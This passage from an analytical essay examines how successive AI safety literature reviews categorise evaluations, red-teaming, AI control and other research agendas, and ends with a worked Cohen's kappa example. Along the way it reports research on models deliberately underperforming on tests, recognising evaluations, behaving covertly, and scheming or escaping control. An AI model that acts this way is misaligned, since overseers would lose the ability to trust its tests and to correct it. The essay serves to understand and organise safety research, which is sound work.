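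The delay is longer for the category as a whole. Truthful AI was testing models by 2022, and the 2023 team listed a 2022 paper under red-teaming. The first group called "Evals" appeared in 2023. The main heading followed in 2025, when the field had existed for at least three years and had grown a great deal.

### Whether testing counts as safety research

The 2023 review included evaluations because its lead author considered them safety work, though not alignment work. The team was less sure a year later, and the 2024 review described evaluations as arguably only a useful input to safety work. It listed "none; a barometer for risk" under the alignment problems that evaluations might help solve.

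A test does not change the model, so any improvement in safety comes from what people do with the result. The 2024 editorial gave two further reasons to doubt evaluations. First, developers would probably train new models on any public set of alignment tests, so the scores would soon become meaningless. Second, a developer who cannot make a convincing safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, is supposed to stop, but the team thought evaluations came with no such rule.

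The main reply, which also came from the team, is that companies and regulators cannot choose precautions without knowing what a model can do. In 2025 the team no longer described evals as possibly outside safety work. It defined its subject as five kinds of work, including "risk awareness", which easily covers tests. The team did not explain the change, which seems to come from the definition. Most capability tests are an input to safety research if that research has to make systems safer, but they are part of it if it also includes finding out how dangerous systems are.

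Red-teaming is easier to defend under either definition, because it finds weaknesses that developers can then repair. The team gave this as its theory of change in 2025. An argument that applies to a test of a model's chemistry knowledge may therefore not apply to red-teaming, the largest agenda under the heading.

The reviews also name outside critics. For capability tests, the 2023 team listed two pieces by Evan Hubinger and one by Shovelain and Mckernon, and in 2024 it added Stephen Casper and the forum writer Jozdien. It gave only names and links, without describing the objections. These critics do not oppose testing in general. The 2024 team named Hubinger among the people doing red-teaming, and the 2025 team named Casper under two evaluation agendas.

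In 2025 the team replaced all of these critics with four papers. Two found that models can often tell when they are being tested and can deliberately underperform. Both are serious problems for a test meant to reassure a regulator, since a model that recognises the test may behave well only while it lasts.

Researchers responded to the criticism by testing for the problems it described. The paper on deliberate underperformance is cited as a critique of capability evals and is also one of the nine papers listed under sandbagging evals. The paper on models that recognise tests is likewise cited as a critique and listed as an output under situational awareness. At least seven works cited as critiques in the section are also listed there as research outputs. Criticism of evaluations therefore adds to the number of papers under the heading, so a funder who sees 183 papers should not assume that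 they all report successful tests.

Another criticism is harder to turn into a new test. Critics of the work on deception and sandbagging say that the scenarios are contrived and that researchers read human motives into what models do. In their view, a model that appears to hide its abilities may only be playing along with an obviously dramatic situation. The theory of change for scheming evals includes a partial answer, which is to examine the model's reasoning as well as its final output, but a model playing a schemer could also write a schemer's reasoning. A developer might still want to know about the behaviour, since a model that plays along in a test could do the same with a customer.

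The team applied a related criticism to the companies. For four of the five in its "Labs" section (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta), it cited a critique of "underelicitation", which means testing a model without trying hard enough to bring out what it can do. It called Meta's underelicitation "extreme".

### Control as one group's project

In 2021, before anyone classified Redwood Research's work as control, Larks tagged its work on violent text "Obstruction", a category that covered nothing else. The 2023 Shallow Review mentioned Redwood's "defunct harmlessness finetunes", probably the same line of research, in one clause of its entry on prosaic alignment.

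That year it listed Redwood's newer project as "Redwood: control evaluations" and estimated, with a question mark, that about ten people worked on it. The project had published one long post and had another on the way. The reviewers could cite only a critique of Redwood in general, which is understandable because the idea was so new that hardly anyone outside had discussed it.

A reader then commented that the team had missed the agenda of making untrusted models safe and useful by surrounding them with filters, other models and people. The reader thought Redwood's evaluations used the same method for a very different purpose, which was to judge whether a model is safe in a given setting rather than to make its use safer. The team added a "Safety scaffolds" entry beneath the first, noted that the two had begun as one initiative, and thanked Zach Stein-Perlman for settling the question.

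The reader's distinction between evaluation and control applies within a single project. Redwood's entry had both words in its title, and the review team could reasonably have put it under "Evals". They put it under "Control the thing", although the researchers evaluated the people and procedures around a model.

The reader later edited the comment to add Redwood's 2023 paper *AI Control*, so these entries came before the main publication, whereas the evaluations entry followed the research by at least a year. The lead author's loose rule for inclusion allowed the review to list a project as soon as people were talking about it. A list built from published papers would have missed the same project.

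### The turn from alignment to control

In its 2024 editorial, the team wrote that the turn towards control instead of alignment, which it had noted the year before, seemed to have continued. The entry for control does not reflect this. Its summary is nearly the same as in 2023, and the staff estimate fell from about ten to nine. The team named Redwood and four individuals, three of whom it had also named the year before. The list of outputs had grown to five, including *AI Control*. "Safety scaffolds" no longer appeared, and no explanation was given.

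The team probably used "control" to mean something broader than Redwood's research. The closest passage in the 2023 editorial describes the field's default approach, which was to combine a dozen methods that work on systems weaker than AGI and hope they would be enough. The methods included training on human feedback, confining the system and choosing its training data. One of the team's labels for this approach was "Shlegeris v1", after Buck Shlegeris of Redwood. People turn to control in this sense when they stop looking for one method that would make AI share human values and settle for several imperfect safeguards.

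In the comments on the 2024 edition, a reader objected to the shift toward control. The reader wrote that people were turning to control because they had given up on aligning AI with human values. The reader considered control unethical and argued that it would fail with systems smarter than the people controlling them, adding that it did not even work on a toddler.

Another reader answered that control widens the margin of safety. If a model is just capable enough to scheme or escape, control measures give people a chance of catching it before a catastrophe. They also let people get useful work, possibly including alignment research, out of more capable models than they could otherwise trust.

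The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the first reader accepted that control works for now. The two readers disagree about whether the extra time it provides will produce better alignment. The objection would be strong against control as a permanent answer, but the second reader defended it as a way to extend a limited period.

A commenter on the 2025 edition argued instead that control increases the danger by reducing the chance of "canaries", apparently meaning small failures that would warn people before a large one. This could be true if control measures prevented incidents without leaving any evidence. But control is also meant to detect attempts at sabotage, and a company that caught its model in one would have evidence at least as clear as an accident would provide, though others would be warned only if the company told them.

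### The entry without a name

In 2025 the entry was titled simply "Control". It listed Redwood, the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several individuals as working on control. Redwood's name no longer suited the title once four other organizations were involved.

The team counted 22 outputs, up from five the year before. Part of the increase comes from seven titles about safety cases, a neighbouring subject that the 2024 entry had only mentioned under "see also". One paper, *Subversion Strategy Eval*, is on both the 2024 and 2025 lists.

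Another, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, seems to be there by mistake. In that paper, "instrumental control" means an AI agent's incentive to influence things around it for its own ends, so the agent is the one exercising control. The language model that first sorted the links may have put the paper there because its title contains the word "control".

The staff estimate of 5 to 50 people is too wide to show a trend, since it is consistent with both a decline from nine people and a fivefold increase. The names and papers are better evidence that more people now work on control and that the work is new.

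The idea behind "Safety scaffolds" also seems to have come back. The 2025 review has an entry called "Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)", which covers layers of defence around a finished model, such as classifiers and monitors, much like those the 2023 entry described. None of the people named in 2023 is named in 2025, and the purpose has shifted towards stopping users who try to misuse a model. The team estimates that more than 100 people work on these safeguards. The two uses that the reader distinguished in 2023 now have separate entries, but the safeguards entry, which has more people, no longer has "control" in its title or summary.

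This second line appears by name as an entry in 2023, not at all in 2024, and as a large agenda in 2025, but most of the work is older than the name. Companies were filtering what their models produced throughout that time, and the 2023 team wrote that many people were doing this in practice and that Redwood was the group giving it a public form.

### Six meanings of one word

"Control the thing" was a main heading in both 2023 and 2024, but the team changed the heading's definition from affecting a model's behaviour to detecting and stopping misbehaviour. The entries under it hardly changed, and iterative alignment was still the largest, so readers could not have used the heading to measure a shift from alignment to control.

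Each use of the word in the reviews needs its own definition.

| Where the word appears | What it means there |
|---|---|
| "Control the thing", Shallow Review, 2023 | Predictably affecting what a model does, by any method |
| "Control the thing", Shallow Review, 2024 | Predictably detecting and stopping a model's misbehaviour |
| The control entries in all three Shallow Reviews | Getting useful work safely from a model that may be trying to get around its safeguards |
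| A remark about OpenAI, Shallow Review, 2024 | Affecting a finished model's answers as it produces them, without further training |
| Singapore Consensus | Monitoring a system after development and intervening when something goes wrong |
| *International AI Safety Report* glossary | The ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it |

Training on human feedback is control only in the first of these senses, or at most the first two. A filter that stops users from asking about bioweapons is control in the Singapore Consensus but not in Redwood's sense, because the danger comes from the user. The *International AI Safety Report* defines control as something people have or lack, so it can discuss losing control in a way that would not make sense if control meant a research agenda.

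In 2025 the team dropped the old heading and split its contents among black-box safety, white-box safety and safety by construction. The explanation beside the black-box heading, "understand and control current model behaviour", kept the broad meaning of "control" and combined the verbs of the two headings the team had just replaced. The review therefore uses "control" broadly in a main heading and narrowly in an entry under it.

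### From a group's name to a heading

Control in Redwood's sense went from an entry named after a group to a generic entry in two years, as other organizations took up the work. Evaluations already had a generic entry in 2023, which covered ARC, Google DeepMind and several others and gave ARC's staff as only part of the estimate. Evaluations became a main heading when the work no longer fit in one entry and the older heading above that entry disappeared.

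Control in Redwood's sense has not become a main heading in any edition of the Shallow Review. The Singapore Consensus has a part called "Control", but most of the work there concerns ordinary monitoring and intervention, so it is not evidence that Redwood's sense has become a main heading elsewhere.

Company organization charts are better evidence that both categories describe how researchers divide their work. In 2025 the reviewers listed an Anthropic team called Control and another called Alignment Evals. Google DeepMind's Loss of Control team covers both subjects. Both companies were using these categories, although they draw the boundary between them differently.

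### Agendas in the graveyard

Categories can also disappear, and the Shallow Review team records some of these cases in its "Graveyard" of work it knows to be inactive. In 2024 it moved one of the five 2023 "Evals" entries there, the Prague group's study of interactions among language models. The team had estimated that four people were working on it.

In the next edition, the subject moved from the graveyard to part of a main heading. The team created the heading "Multi-agent first" in 2025, and its entries on aligning several AI systems include papers on how language models form conventions, cooperate and play games with one another. Under this heading the team again names Jan Kulveit, whom it had named in the 2023 entry, and his Prague group. The group may well have stopped that particular project in 2024, but the description the team had put in the graveyard also fitted a growing area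 of research.

The search for odd behaviour still had an entry under "Evals" in 2024. In 2025 the team instead listed very similar work, with one of the same examples, as "Model psychopathology" under black-box safety, and estimated that 5 to 20 people worked on it. The team had not regarded this research as an agenda in 2023 and 2024. The new title made it look like one, although the purpose was still to collect strange cases that a theory would have to explain.

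Merging entries can also make an agenda seem to vanish. In 2024, "Control the thing" included an entry for Cadenza's lie detectors and another, "Indirect deception monitoring", for other work on detecting lies. The 2025 edition has one entry for lie and deception detectors, with Cadenza first among the names and an estimate of 10 to 50 people. The subject had grown, even though the two earlier titles were gone.

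The graveyard mixes units even more than the main list does. The 2024 version includes an institute (the Future of Humanity Institute), a research programme (MIRI's agent foundations), a laboratory that had moved, and the name of a team. It also lists fourteen people under "Old-school OpenAI". At least four of them had only left a job, and the same edition names them as active under other headings. Jan Leike appears under weak-to-strong generalization, and Daniel Kokotajlo under a method for keeping a model's written reasoning honest. The review team added to MIRI's entry that some of its researchers were continuing elsewhere. The 2025 edition lists a paper by Scott Garrabrant, one of the people behind MIRI's 2016 theory, under another theoretical agenda.

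The 2025 graveyard is much shorter. It lists half of FAIR, Meta's long-standing research laboratory, and "Science of Evals", the attempt to make testing more rigorous. The team declared research on how to evaluate models inactive in the same edition in which it made evaluations a main heading.

"Science of Evals" had no entry of its own in either earlier edition. In 2024 it appeared only as a link to *We need a Science of Evals* in a list of discussions about method. The team qualified the topic's inactive status with "but see" and another link. Such work also continues under the main heading, including a literature review of evaluation methods, a paper on best practices for building rigorous agent tests and a list of more than 100 open problems in evals. Perhaps nobody was pursuing it as an organised programme any more. That would matter to a funder worried about models that recognise tests,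 but the funder could easily misread the label as a sign that researchers had stopped asking whether their tests work.

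## The same papers under every scheme

Both the research and the reviewers' categories change over time, so it is hard to tell which change explains a difference between two reviews. If the same few works are classified under every scheme, any differences come from the schemes. Three works from 2025 suit this comparison because some are much easier to classify than others.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to reason about written rules against covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately underperforming, then tested them in situations unlike those in training. Covert behaviour became much rarer but did not disappear, and part of the drop may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

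In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared the internals of models before and after narrow harmful training. They found patterns that drive misbehaviour beyond the area of that training, the strongest of which resembles a toxic character. A small amount of further training on harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving propose that one AI system break a hard claim into smaller claims while another gives a probability for each. They argue that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can then win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest opponent, even one whose arguments are hard to untangle.

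The table shows where the three works fall under each scheme. The technique row copies the listings in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, and the two rows below it use the values its team gave those agendas. The other rows follow each review's own rules or headings. An asterisk marks a placement that careful reviewers could disagree about.

| Scheme | Stress Testing | Persona Features | Prover-Estimator Debate |
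|---|---|---|---|
| Organization (Larks, 2021 rule) | Apollo Research | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Named agenda (Shallow Review, 2024) | Capability and safety evaluations* | Sparse coding* | Debate |
| Technique (Shallow Review, 2025) | OpenAI; scheming evals; red-teaming | OpenAI; character training; emergent misalignment; model diffing | Debate; using existing models to align new ones |
| Problem from davidad's list (2025) | Fooled supervisors, and others | Fooled supervisors, and others | Fooled supervisors, and fragile values |
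| Target case (2025) | Pessimistic or average* | Pessimistic | Worst case |
| Threat model (*International AI Safety Report*, 2026) | Loss of control | Loss of control* | Loss of control* |
| Stage (Singapore Consensus, 2026) | Risk assessment* | Development | Control |

### Why the papers go where they do

Larks's last rule assigned each paper to its first author's organization. Schoen works at Apollo, so *Stress Testing* would have counted as Apollo's, with a mention in OpenAI's entry. The 2025 Shallow Review has a section for large companies but none for non-profits, and it lists the paper under OpenAI. That section doesn't list the debate work under any organization. It names Brown-Cohen among Google DeepMind's researchers but doesn't include the work among the company's fourteen outputs, and Irving's employer, the UK AI Security Institute, is not a company.

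*Stress Testing* could go under three of the headings in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, judging by where that review put closely related papers. The review lists the original paper on deliberative alignment, the training method that Schoen and colleagues tested, under iterative alignment and again under one of OpenAI's teams. It lists Apollo's earlier demonstration of scheming under evaluations. Evaluations seems the best choice for *Stress Testing* because most of the paper is about how to test such training, but someone who cares more about the training would choose iterative alignment.

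*Persona Features* is hard to place because emergent misalignment had no entry in 2024. A reviewer could file the paper by its method, under sparse coding, or by its subject, under "Eliciting model anomalies", as another strange finding about models.

Listing a paper under several agendas can give it conflicting fields, as the two rows show. *Stress Testing* has a pessimistic target case under scheming evals and an average one under red-teaming, though the researchers' expectations about AI are the same in both. A field describes an agenda's typical paper, so it can be wrong for a particular one. The team's approach field for emergent misalignment is "behaviorist science", the study of inputs and outputs, but Wang and colleagues did much of their work on the model's internals.

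*Stress Testing* clearly belongs under loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, because scheming is close to the centre of that category. *Persona Features* takes more judgement. If a company caused emergent misalignment by accident, that would be a malfunction, but if a criminal trained a downloaded model on harmful examples, that would be malicious use. Debate could help people catch any mistake they cannot check themselves, including ordinary errors that belong under reliability.

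In the Singapore Consensus, *Stress Testing* could go under risk assessment because it measures how often models act covertly, under design because it concerns a training method, or under verification because the researchers attacked the result of that training. *Persona Features* fits the 2026 section on understanding system behaviour and cognition, which is part of development. The debate work goes under control, which includes scalable oversight.

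### What the schemes share

Six of the twenty-one placements need a judgement, three of them for *Stress Testing*, two for *Persona Features* and one for the debate work. The debate work, by Brown-Cohen and Irving, covers a single technique that reviewers have known by name for years, and most schemes have an obvious place for it. *Stress Testing*, by Schoen and colleagues, combines a training method, a set of tests and an attack. Reviewers will agree on where to put papers like the debate work whichever property they sort by, so a scheme that looks clear when illustrated with well-known techniques may still be hard to apply to a large share of new work.

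Reviewers also need a place for work that does not fit their categories. Larks had a final section for papers from outside the listed organizations, and the 2024 Shallow Review team had "Miscellaneous". The 2025 team removed that heading but kept smaller versions of it: "Other evals" with 20 outputs, "Other interpretability" with 19 and "Other corrigibility" with 9. Together these hold about 6% of the outputs listed under the research headings. That share excludes papers that the team put under a named agenda only because no other heading fit better.

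The best place for a paper also depends on the reader. A donor deciding whether to support Apollo needs to find *Stress Testing* under Apollo. An official who wants to know whether anyone can reduce scheming will look under loss of control, and a student who wants to learn how to build such tests will look under evaluations.

### Credit, duplicates and gaps

The schemes differ most in which organizations they credit. Under Larks's rule, the three works belong to three organizations, but the company section of the 2025 Shallow Review credits two of them to OpenAI and the third to no one. A funder who used that section to see who does research on scheming would overestimate OpenAI's contribution and might miss Apollo's.

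The reviews also differ in how often they repeat a work. The 2025 team lists *Stress Testing* three times, *Persona Features* four times and the debate work twice, which makes nine listings for three works. OpenAI's list also contains a post announcing the research in *Persona Features*, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, so those findings appear a fifth time. Larks's rule would produce three entries, so someone comparing the two reviews by counting papers would conclude that three times as much work had been done.

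A scheme with few categories avoids repetition but does less to separate papers. All three works fall under loss of control, which is correct but gives an official little idea of how they differ. The only property in the Shallow Review that also groups them together is davidad's problem that a superintelligence can fool its supervisors. That grouping is more useful because it shows that a training method, a study of model internals and a theory of debate might contribute to the same goal.

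Each scheme also leaves different categories empty. Sorting the three works by threat model leaves malicious use and systemic risks empty, which reflects the Shallow Review's scope more than a shortage of research. Sorting them by stage leaves societal resilience empty for much the same reason. Sorting them by organization leaves no visible gap.

### Five agendas from 2023, two years later

The next table does the same for whole agendas, matching five entries from the 2023 Shallow Review to their nearest equivalents in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. It includes the team's estimates of full-time staff.

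| 2023 agenda | Staff, 2023 | Place in 2025 | Staff, 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious mechanistic interpretability | about 80 | Reverse engineering; sparse coding | 100–200; 50–100 | Split |
| ARC Theory | no estimate | Heuristic explanations; extracting latent knowledge | 1–10; 20–40 | Split between two main headings |
| FOCAL | 7 | Theory for aligning multiple AIs; tools for aligning multiple AIs | 10; 10–15 | Merged with other groups' work |
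| Concept extrapolation | about 4 | No entry, but a related paper in two places | none | Lost its name |
| Imitation learning | no estimate | No entry | none | Lost |

Ambitious mechanistic interpretability meant working out a model's algorithms completely, from the smallest parts up. Its listed results in 2023 included work on sparse coding, which now has its own entry. The 2025 estimates for the two entries total 150 to 300 people. Growth of that size is plausible, but the team names the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao under both entries, so the sum includes at least one person twice.

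ARC Theory was the theoretical side of the Alignment Research Center, and its 2023 entry named Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. The 2025 review lists Xu in "Theory" under heuristic explanations, an attempt to predict a network's rare extreme behaviour by formal argument. It lists Christiano in "White-box safety" under extracting latent knowledge. A reader looking for work on the group's original aim, getting honest reports out of a model that has reason to hide what it knows, would have to check both categories.

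FOCAL is a group around Vincent Conitzer that applies game theory to AI. By 2025 its work was part of two entries, both of which name Conitzer and his colleague Caspar Oesterheld. Because many others share those entries, the estimates for them don't show whether FOCAL grew.

Concept extrapolation was Stuart Armstrong's project to extend what a model has learned to new situations. It has had no entry since 2023, but the 2025 team names Armstrong under iterative alignment and lists a paper there, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, that appears to continue the work. The team also lists the paper under "Aligning to the social contract", where it seems out of place among works on law and civic principles.

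Imitation learning, which meant training models to copy what people do, is the only agenda that has really disappeared. Neither later edition has an entry for it, and the 2024 team did not list it among inactive agendas or those without public output. The closest entry in 2025 is a paper arguing that imitation learning is probably safe, which the team lists under behaviour alignment theory. The reviews don't show whether the researchers stopped, moved to other work or were left out.

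### Papers that changed places

The two latest editions also list some of the same papers, which provides a rough natural experiment. The team classified each of the following works twice, about a year apart.

| Paper | Place in 2024 | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* | Iterative alignment | Aligning to context |
| *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* | Assistance games and reward learning | RL safety |
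| *Gradient Routing* | Shard theory | Unlearning |
| *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* | EleutherAI's interpretability work | Monitoring concepts |
| *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting SAE Features* | Sparse coding | Activation engineering |
| *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* | AI tools that explain AI (Transluce) | Red-teaming |

The first two papers moved to categories that did not exist in 2024, and the next two had been in categories that were gone by 2025. Shard theory, for example, which models an agent as a collection of competing influences, had an entry in 2024 but only a "see also" link in 2025. All four moves result from the 2025 review's new category tree.

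The last two papers did not have to move, because sparse coding, activation engineering, Transluce's tools and red-teaming each had an entry in both years. The steering paper uses sparse coding to find better ways of changing a model's activity, so it fits under either sparse coding or activation engineering. The investigator paper trains a model to search for prompts that make another model behave in a given way. In 2025 the team moved it to red-teaming but kept a later work on investigator agents under Transluce's tools, which separated two works on the same idea.

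These six papers were chosen because they moved between headings, so they cannot show how often papers move. Others, such as *Subversion Strategy Eval*, stayed under the same heading, which in its case was control. The six cases do show that some papers were reclassified between editions because reviewers read them differently the second time, even though neither the research nor the headings had changed.

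### Counting people and links

Staff estimates for iterative alignment, the largest agenda in the field, are about 1,000 for 2023, more than 1,000 for 2024 and more than 500 for 2025. On a plot, the agenda would appear to lose half its staff between 2024 and 2025.

The figures do not support that, because "more than 500" and "more than 1,000" are only minimums. A true number of 1,200 in both years would be consistent with both. The 2025 team also qualified its estimate with the words "in some sense".

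The entry's boundaries also changed. In 2023 it covered training on AI-generated feedback and constitutional methods, in which developers train a model on written principles. By 2025 model specs and constitutions had their own entry, as did synthetic data for alignment, with 50 to 150 people. The 2023 team also counted the data company Scale and an open-source group at Hugging Face, while the 2025 estimate refers to the post-training teams at most labs. Each of these changes could lower the estimated headcount even if no one stopped doing the work.

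Estimates within one edition can overlap too. In 2025 the entries for pragmatic interpretability and other interpretability list the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 people. The team probably split one entry in two and copied the details. Adding the two estimates would give 60 to 120 people, but the true total may be no more than 60.

The count of links rose from about 200 to 300 and then to 800. The team attributes the last increase partly to a harder search. It also estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, without specifying whether that means people, papers or something else. If it means papers, growth alone would have taken 300 links to 360, so most of the increase to 800 would come from the way the team searched.

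The change in method makes this believable. For the 2024 edition, the team collected every Alignment Forum post but reviewed only the top 100 by readers' votes and novelty, and it described its inclusion criterion as "vibes". For the 2025 edition, it processed all the posts and a far larger collection of preprints.

The periods also overlap, since the 2024 edition covers work up to late December and the 2025 edition starts a month before that. The paper that introduced deliberative alignment came out in December 2024 and is in both. Adding the two years' links would count it twice, along with several papers in the table above that are in both editions because the team made exceptions to its starting date.

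A fair comparison would use the same search and the same classification rule for both years. Filing the 2024 list under the 2025 headings and comparing the shares would remove the effect of the new headings, but not that of the wider search. It would also depend on two people filing a paper in the same place, and the case of *Stress Testing* shows that they may not.

### Testing whether two people sort alike

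There is a standard way to find out. Two people sort the same papers under the same headings without consulting each other, and then compare their answers. The simplest measure is the share of papers on which they agree, but that share is misleading on its own, because two people who placed papers at random would still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

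kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that the two always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance would produce.

Suppose that Ann and Ben each sort 50 papers under three headings. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Ben: evaluation | Ben: interpretability | Ben: training | Ann's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: evaluation | 16 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
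| Ann: interpretability | 2 | 11 | 2 | 15 |
| Ann: training | 4 | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| Ben's total | 22 | 14 | 14 | 50 |

Ann and Ben agree on the papers along the diagonal, which are 16 + 11 + 9 = 36 of the 50, or 72%. Ann puts 40% of the papers under evaluation and Ben 44%, so if they sorted at random in those proportions, both would choose evaluation for 0.40 × 0.44 = 17.6% of the papers. The same calculation gives 0.30 × 0.28 = 8.4% for interpretability and another 8.4% for training, so the total chance agreement is 34.4%.

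kappa = (0.72 − 0.344) / (1 − 0.344) = 0.57

That kappa is moderate by a common rule of thumb. The table is more useful because it shows where the two sorters disagree. Seven of the 14 disagreements are between evaluation and training, the same difficulty that *Stress Testing* raises. The sorters could write a rule for these cases, for example that a paper goes under training only if it introduces the method it tests, and then sort a fresh set of papers to see whether kappa rises.

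The correction for chance matters most for small headings. Suppose Ann and Ben decide only whether each of the 50 papers belongs under control. Each says yes to five, but only one paper is on both lists. They still agree on 42 papers, or 84%, because both said no to 41. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11, which reflects how little they agree on which papers belong under control.

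This second form of the test, which asks a separate yes-or-no question for each heading, suits a review such as the 2025 Shallow Review, where a paper can appear in several places. Ordinary kappa assumes that each paper gets only one heading. The sample would need more than 50 papers, because the 2025 edition has 74 research agendas and most of them would otherwise get none. Testing the seven main research headings first would be more practical.

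None of the three Shallow Reviews reports such a test, and neither does *Methodology*. The team divided the agendas among its members, so for much of the tree, each final list reflects one person's decisions. The team also asked outside researchers to review the draft, but people checking a finished list mostly notice errors and omissions, and seldom object to a paper that could equally have gone elsewhere.

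The team could run a partial test by comparing the provisional agenda a language model gave each link with the one people later chose. If people saw the model's label before choosing their own, the comparison would overstate their agreement. Asking two members to reclassify a few hundred of the published links without seeing any labels would take longer but give a more reliable answer.

Larks sorted the papers alone, so agreement between sorters could not be measured. The *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus sort risks or research areas and cite papers only in support, so testing either one would require a separate list of papers.

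Agreement would probably differ a good deal between schemes. Two people using Larks's rule would nearly always agree, except on occasional papers by visiting interns. Two people assigning target cases might not, since the Shallow Review team changed its own answers for several agendas within a year. A high kappa would not make a scheme useful, because two people could sort papers by the first letter of the author's surname almost without error. A low kappa for a heading would give readers reason to distrust the counts under it, even if the groupings still helped them find related work.
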